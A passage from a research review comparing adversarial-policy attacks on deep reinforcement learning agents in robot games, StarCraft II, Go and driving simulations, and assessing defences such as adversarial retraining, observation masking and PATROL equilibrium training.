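Only Zheng and colleagues compare their result directly with the 2022 attack. They quote its published 76% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, without running it themselves, and conclude that their 83.91% is substantially better. They do not mention Kick-And-Defend, where the 2022 attack has the higher published figure, 84% to their 57%.

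Neither comparison is reliable. Results for the value-difference attack alone vary by 8 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 15 in Sumo-Humans, depending on who trained and tested it. An 8-point lead over a number from another paper could come entirely from differences in victims, training time or evaluation. The gains that Gong and colleagues measured over their own baseline are more reliable, since both attacks ran under the same conditions. For the same reason, the 36-point gain from imitation in Sumo-Humans is good evidence that the 2022 attack left a lot of room for improvement in that game, although nobody has compared the two attacks directly.

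### Beyond two-player contests

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker is the victim's opponent. Its attackers are bystanders that share the environment but take no part in the contest, such as neutral soldiers in StarCraft II. They earn rewards for damage to the victims and delays to the victims' task, so they don't need to know the victims' rewards. On a StarCraft II map with eight soldiers on each side, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. In a simulated highway scenario, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. These experiments do not include the 2022 attack.

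The closest successor to that attack comes from *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, which Cai, Cui and colleagues presented in 2025. The paper uses nearly the same algorithm to train a car that causes crashes with a self-driving car at simulated junctions. Its surrogate learns from a guess at the victim's reward, which combines reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and accelerating smoothly.

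They measured how often the victim crashed with different parts of the method in place.

| Scenario | PPO alone | With surrogate, no curiosity | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing without traffic lights | 21.6% | 22.2% | 83.4% |
| Right turn with traffic lights | 7.3% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Left turn with traffic lights | 2.2% | 3.5% | 46.0% |

Estimating the victim's value made almost no difference until curiosity gave the attacker a reason to explore. This is consistent with the attacker being rewarded only when a crash happens, since an attacker that never causes one has nothing to learn from. The gains at the crossing and the left turn are much larger than any in the 2022 paper, but they are little evidence that victim-awareness helps, because Cai and colleagues did not test curiosity on raw observations, which might have achieved the same gains.

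The full method was not always the strongest, either. At the right turn, two other standard learning algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, caused slightly more crashes. Cai and colleagues also repeat the t-SNE argument, reporting that the victim's actions spread more widely against their attacker than against the others, but at the right turn this wider spread did not come with the most crashes.

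## How the attack fares against two defences

Gong and colleagues tested their attack against two defences from earlier papers. Adversarial retraining trains the victim further against the attacker, while observation masking hides the attacker from the victim. Both tables below show the victim's non-loss rate, so a higher number means a better defence.

### Retraining the victim

Adversarial retraining reverses the roles in the attack by fixing the attacker's policy and training the victim, starting from the victim's existing weights. For each game, Gong and colleagues took their best attacker and trained the victim against it with five random seeds, for 10 million steps in the robot games and 1.5 million in StarCraft II. For the robots, this adds only about 1% to the victim's original training. The retrained victim then played the same attacker, a value-difference attacker and a regular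 opponent. Each cell shows the victim's non-loss rate, in percent, before and after retraining.

| Game | New attack | Value-difference attack | Regular opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-And-Defend | 16 → 51 | 23 → 41 | 48 → 30 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 18 → 76 | 28 → 49 | 55 → 37 |
| Sumo-Humans | 58 → 75 | 57 → 56 | 67 → 41 |
| Sumo-Ants | 89 → 89 | 94 → 96 | 55 → 50 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 70 → 72 | 97 → 96 | 58 → 59 |
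| StarCraft II | 3 → 76 | 2 → 79 | 68 → 94 |

Against the new attack, retraining helped most in StarCraft II and You-Shall-Not-Pass. The gain in Kick-And-Defend is less certain, because the paper's plot of the retraining shows 45% instead of 51%. In Sumo-Humans, many of the games that the victim doesn't lose are draws, and it wins only 46%.

The changes in the ant games are small and could be due to chance. The victim had little room to improve in Sumo-Ants, since the attacker's many draws count in the victim's favour here. It had more room in Run-To-Goal-Ants, but it lost 30% of races before retraining and 28% afterwards. That would make sense if the attacker simply runs well, since a little practice may correct a specific mistake but is less likely to make the victim faster.

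### Protection against the older attack

The protection that the victim gained from practice against the new attacker carried over fully to the value-difference attacker in StarCraft II, only partly in Kick-And-Defend and You-Shall-Not-Pass, and not at all in Sumo-Humans.

One possible reason is that the two attacks exploit partly different weaknesses, as Gong and colleagues believe. Another is that the victim learned to handle one particular attacker and little else. They trained five attackers for every game and used only the best one for retraining, so they could have checked the second explanation with little extra work by testing the retrained victim against the other four. Losing to those as well would have shown that the victim had learned too narrow a lesson, but they report no such games.

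Guo and colleagues found in 2021 that retraining a victim against a stronger attack protects it from a weaker one more reliably than the reverse. Their victims retrained against the value-difference attack avoided defeat in 66% to 99% of games against the 2019 attack. When they retrained the StarCraft II victim against the 2019 attack, it avoided defeat in 87% of games against that attack but in only 4% against the value-difference attack. They therefore advised developers to retrain against the strongest attack available. In the 2022 results, however, this approach gave limited protection in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a victim retrained against the new, stronger attack still lost 51% of games to the older one.

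### The cost against regular opponents

Retraining made the victims worse at ordinary play in all three humanoid games. A regular opponent beat the retrained victims in 59% to 70% of games, more often than the new attacker did.

A fairer measure of the defence is the victim's result against whichever of the three opponents beats it most often. By that measure, retraining raised the victim's non-loss rate from 16% to 30% in Kick-And-Defend and from 18% to 37% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, but lowered it from 57% to 41% in Sumo-Humans. The improvement was large only in StarCraft II, where the rate rose from 2% to 76%.

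How well a retrained victim plays against regular opponents depends on which opponents it trains against. Gleave and colleagues retrained the You-Shall-Not-Pass runner in two ways. One runner faced only the attacker, while the other faced either the attacker or a regular opponent, chosen at random at the start of each game. Both methods cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against a regular opponent, a common problem when a neural network trains on a new task without further training on the old one. Mixed training mostly prevented this, though the regular opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

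Guo and colleagues also mixed ordinary games into the retraining, and their victims lost almost no skill against regular opponents. Non-loss rates in those matches changed by between −1 and +5 percentage points in the four robot games and rose from 47% to 87% in StarCraft II. The Kick-And-Defend result is weak evidence, because the victim avoided defeat in only 14% of games before retraining and so had little skill to lose.

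Gong and colleagues do not say whether they mixed ordinary games into the retraining. In their code, released as *Replication Package for "Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies"* (2022), the StarCraft II retraining script is named "adv_mixretrain_rnd.py", while the one for the robot games is named "victim_train.py". The names suggest, though only weakly, that only the StarCraft II victim had mixed practice. This would fit the results, since that victim improved against regular opponents and the humanoids got worse. If the regular opponent in the mix was also the one in the test, part of the StarCraft II improvement may come from practice against that specific player.

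Adversarial training may also lower normal performance partly because it is hard to train against a strong adversary. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied single robots whose observations an attacker slightly alters, with no opposing player. Adversarial training made the robots more robust but cut their normal scores by 32% to 72% in four tasks. In the theory they use, the best policy for normal conditions is also the most robust one, so the two aims need not conflict. They argue that the strongest adversaries cause training to get stuck on robust but mediocre policies that no small change can improve. Adjusting the adversary's strength gave better scores both with and without an attack. Nobody has shown that the same remedy works in two-player games.

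### Training a new attacker

The main gap in the 2022 retraining experiment is that Gong and colleagues never trained a new attacker against the retrained victims. A deployed victim's policy stays fixed, so an attacker can train against each retrained version the developer releases.

Gleave and colleagues did run this test in You-Shall-Not-Pass, training new attackers against both retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often against these runners as the original attacker had against the original runner. They also beat the original runner.

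The original attacker made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the defence seemed to have removed the runner's vulnerability to attacks that confuse it. They suggested training against a growing and more varied set of opponents. But the runner still lost as often as before, so it was no safer in practice. The rise from 18% to 76% in the 2022 experiment shows that the victim can learn to beat a known attacker, but it is little evidence of how the victim would do against a new one.

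### Hiding the attacker from the victim

Observation masking sets the part of the victim's observation that describes its opponent to constant values, without training the victim further. Gong and colleagues played 100 games with the best attacker of each kind, and the table shows the victim's non-loss rate, in percent, before and after masking.

| Game | New attack | Value-difference attack |
|---|---|---|
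| Kick-And-Defend | 16 → 90 | 23 → 94 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 18 → 40 | 28 → 99 |
| Sumo-Humans | 58 → 70 | 57 → 76 |
| Sumo-Ants | 89 → 91 | 94 → 93 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 70 → 73 | 97 → 99 |
| StarCraft II | 14, up from 3 | 18, up from 2 |

The paper concludes that its attack is harder to defend against with masking. Masked victims did worse against it than against the comparison attack in every game, by 17 percentage points on average, but most of this difference comes from two games. In Run-To-Goal-Ants, the gap between the attacks was 26 points with masking and 27 without, so it isn't evidence that masking works less well against the paper's attack. Summed over all six games, masking widened the gap by 54 points, 49 of them in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

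The result in that game also conflicts with the paper's general explanation that the attackers win by manipulating what the victim sees. A masked runner still senses its own body, including contact forces, but receives no information about the blocker's position, so the blocker can affect it only by touching it. Masking alone doesn't stop the runner, since it reached the line in 99% of games against the value-difference attacker. The new attacker must therefore have physically stopped the runner in most of the 60% of games it still won.

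The attacker may have learned to trip the runner, like the second generation of attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained. The masking result is better evidence than the t-SNE plots that the 2022 attack can find a different kind of trick, although it comes from a single attacker in one game. The figure for the older attack is unlikely to be a fluke, because Guo and colleagues had already measured almost the same figure, 98%, in their own masking test.

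In StarCraft II, masking barely helped against either attack. Blindness alone doesn't explain the losses, because in Guo and colleagues' experiments a masked victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the 2019 attacker but in only 24% against the value-difference attacker. The stronger attackers seem to win mainly through what they do to the victim's forces, whether or not the victim can see them.

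Masking is more useful for finding out how an attack works than as a defence. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, Gleave and colleagues found that a regular blocker beat the masked runner in 78% of games and the normal runner in 47%. These networks cannot reliably ignore unhelpful information, as an ideal reasoner would, so the same observations that help them against regular opponents also expose them to attack.

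To benefit from masking, a developer would need to recognize attackers and hide only them from the victim. Gong and colleagues did not test masked victims against regular opponents or train a new attacker against a masked victim. Training would reward such an attacker for blocking the victim.

### Retraining in rounds

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the game of matching pennies to show why retraining the victim each time a new attacker defeats it can fail. Two players each show heads or tails, and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim shows tails slightly more often than heads, the attacker's best reply is always to show heads. Retraining then teaches the victim to show heads every time, the next attacker always shows tails, and the victim switches to tails. The cycle never ends, although the victim could protect itself by choosing at random with equal odds.

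Ten rounds of alternating training did not bring the players to a stable pair of policies in You-Shall-Not-Pass, StarCraft II, a simulated game of Pong or a simple mathematical game.

This problem can shrink if the attacker learns much faster than the victim. The attacker then stays close to its best reply, and the victim adjusts gradually to its worst opponent. In matching pennies, the victim would move towards equal odds and stay near them instead of jumping between heads and tails.

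Training against more varied opponents can also help. Czempin and Gleave trained victims against populations of opponents in two games with small observations. Attackers needed more training to beat these victims, and larger populations gave more protection, but the defence did not rule out attacks.

The Go experiments are a harder test because the victims are so strong. Tseng and colleagues used new attackers to overcome three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences had stopped the known attacks. Most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the old one, in which the attacker lets the program build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The programs had learned to resist particular versions of this trick, but not to judge such rings correctly in general. None of these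 experiments included the 2022 attack.

### Training towards an equilibrium

The defence in the *PATROL* paper aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Let V(x, y) be the first player's value when it plays policy x and its opponent plays y. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium pair x*, y* satisfies

V(x, y*) ≤ V(x*, y*) ≤ V(x*, y)

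for every x and y. The right-hand side is the useful part for a defender. Whatever policy y an attacker finds, the first player's value cannot fall below V(x*, y*).

PATROL searches for such a pair by training several policies for each side. In every round, it uses PPO to train each policy against the opponent in the collection that does best against it. Guo and colleagues used two policies per side and found little benefit from a third. Training took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary self-play.

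Even an exact guarantee could be of limited use, because it protects only a player's equilibrium value, which may be low. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, one of the two PATROL players won 24% of games against the other. If those policies are an equilibrium, an attacker can hold that player to 24% without exploiting any mistake. The guarantee also applies only to zero-sum games, so it does not cover games with intermediate rewards like those in StarCraft II.

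The proof also has weaknesses. It assumes that the collection is large enough to contain the best possible reply to each policy, which is hard to believe when it holds only two policies per side. It also derives an inequality for two successive policies in training, then applies it to the equilibrium policy, which may be far from both. This step would be valid if the value function were concave, with no false peaks where training could get stuck, but the theorem is supposed to cover games without this property, including the robot games. The evidence for PATROL's robustness therefore comes more from its experiments than from its proof.

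In those experiments, the 2019 attack won less often against PATROL's policies than against policies from self-play, although the difference was unclear in Sumo-Ants. On average, it also did no better than the opponent that PATROL had trained alongside the victim, as one would expect near an equilibrium. The defence didn't weaken ordinary play. In Kick-And-Defend, for example, one of the agents released by Bansal and colleagues won 12% of games against a PATROL player, compared with 52% against a self-play player.

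Guo and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to change the victim's actions as much as possible, and ran the value-difference attack on a version of You-Shall-Not-Pass with intermediate rewards. PATROL held up better than self-play in both tests. They did not test the 2022 attack. Testing newer attacks would also be useful. *Improving Adversarial Training for Two-Player Competitive Games via Episodic Reward Engineering*, for instance, describes an attacker that remembers how earlier games turned out and earns extra reward for returning to states that led to wins.
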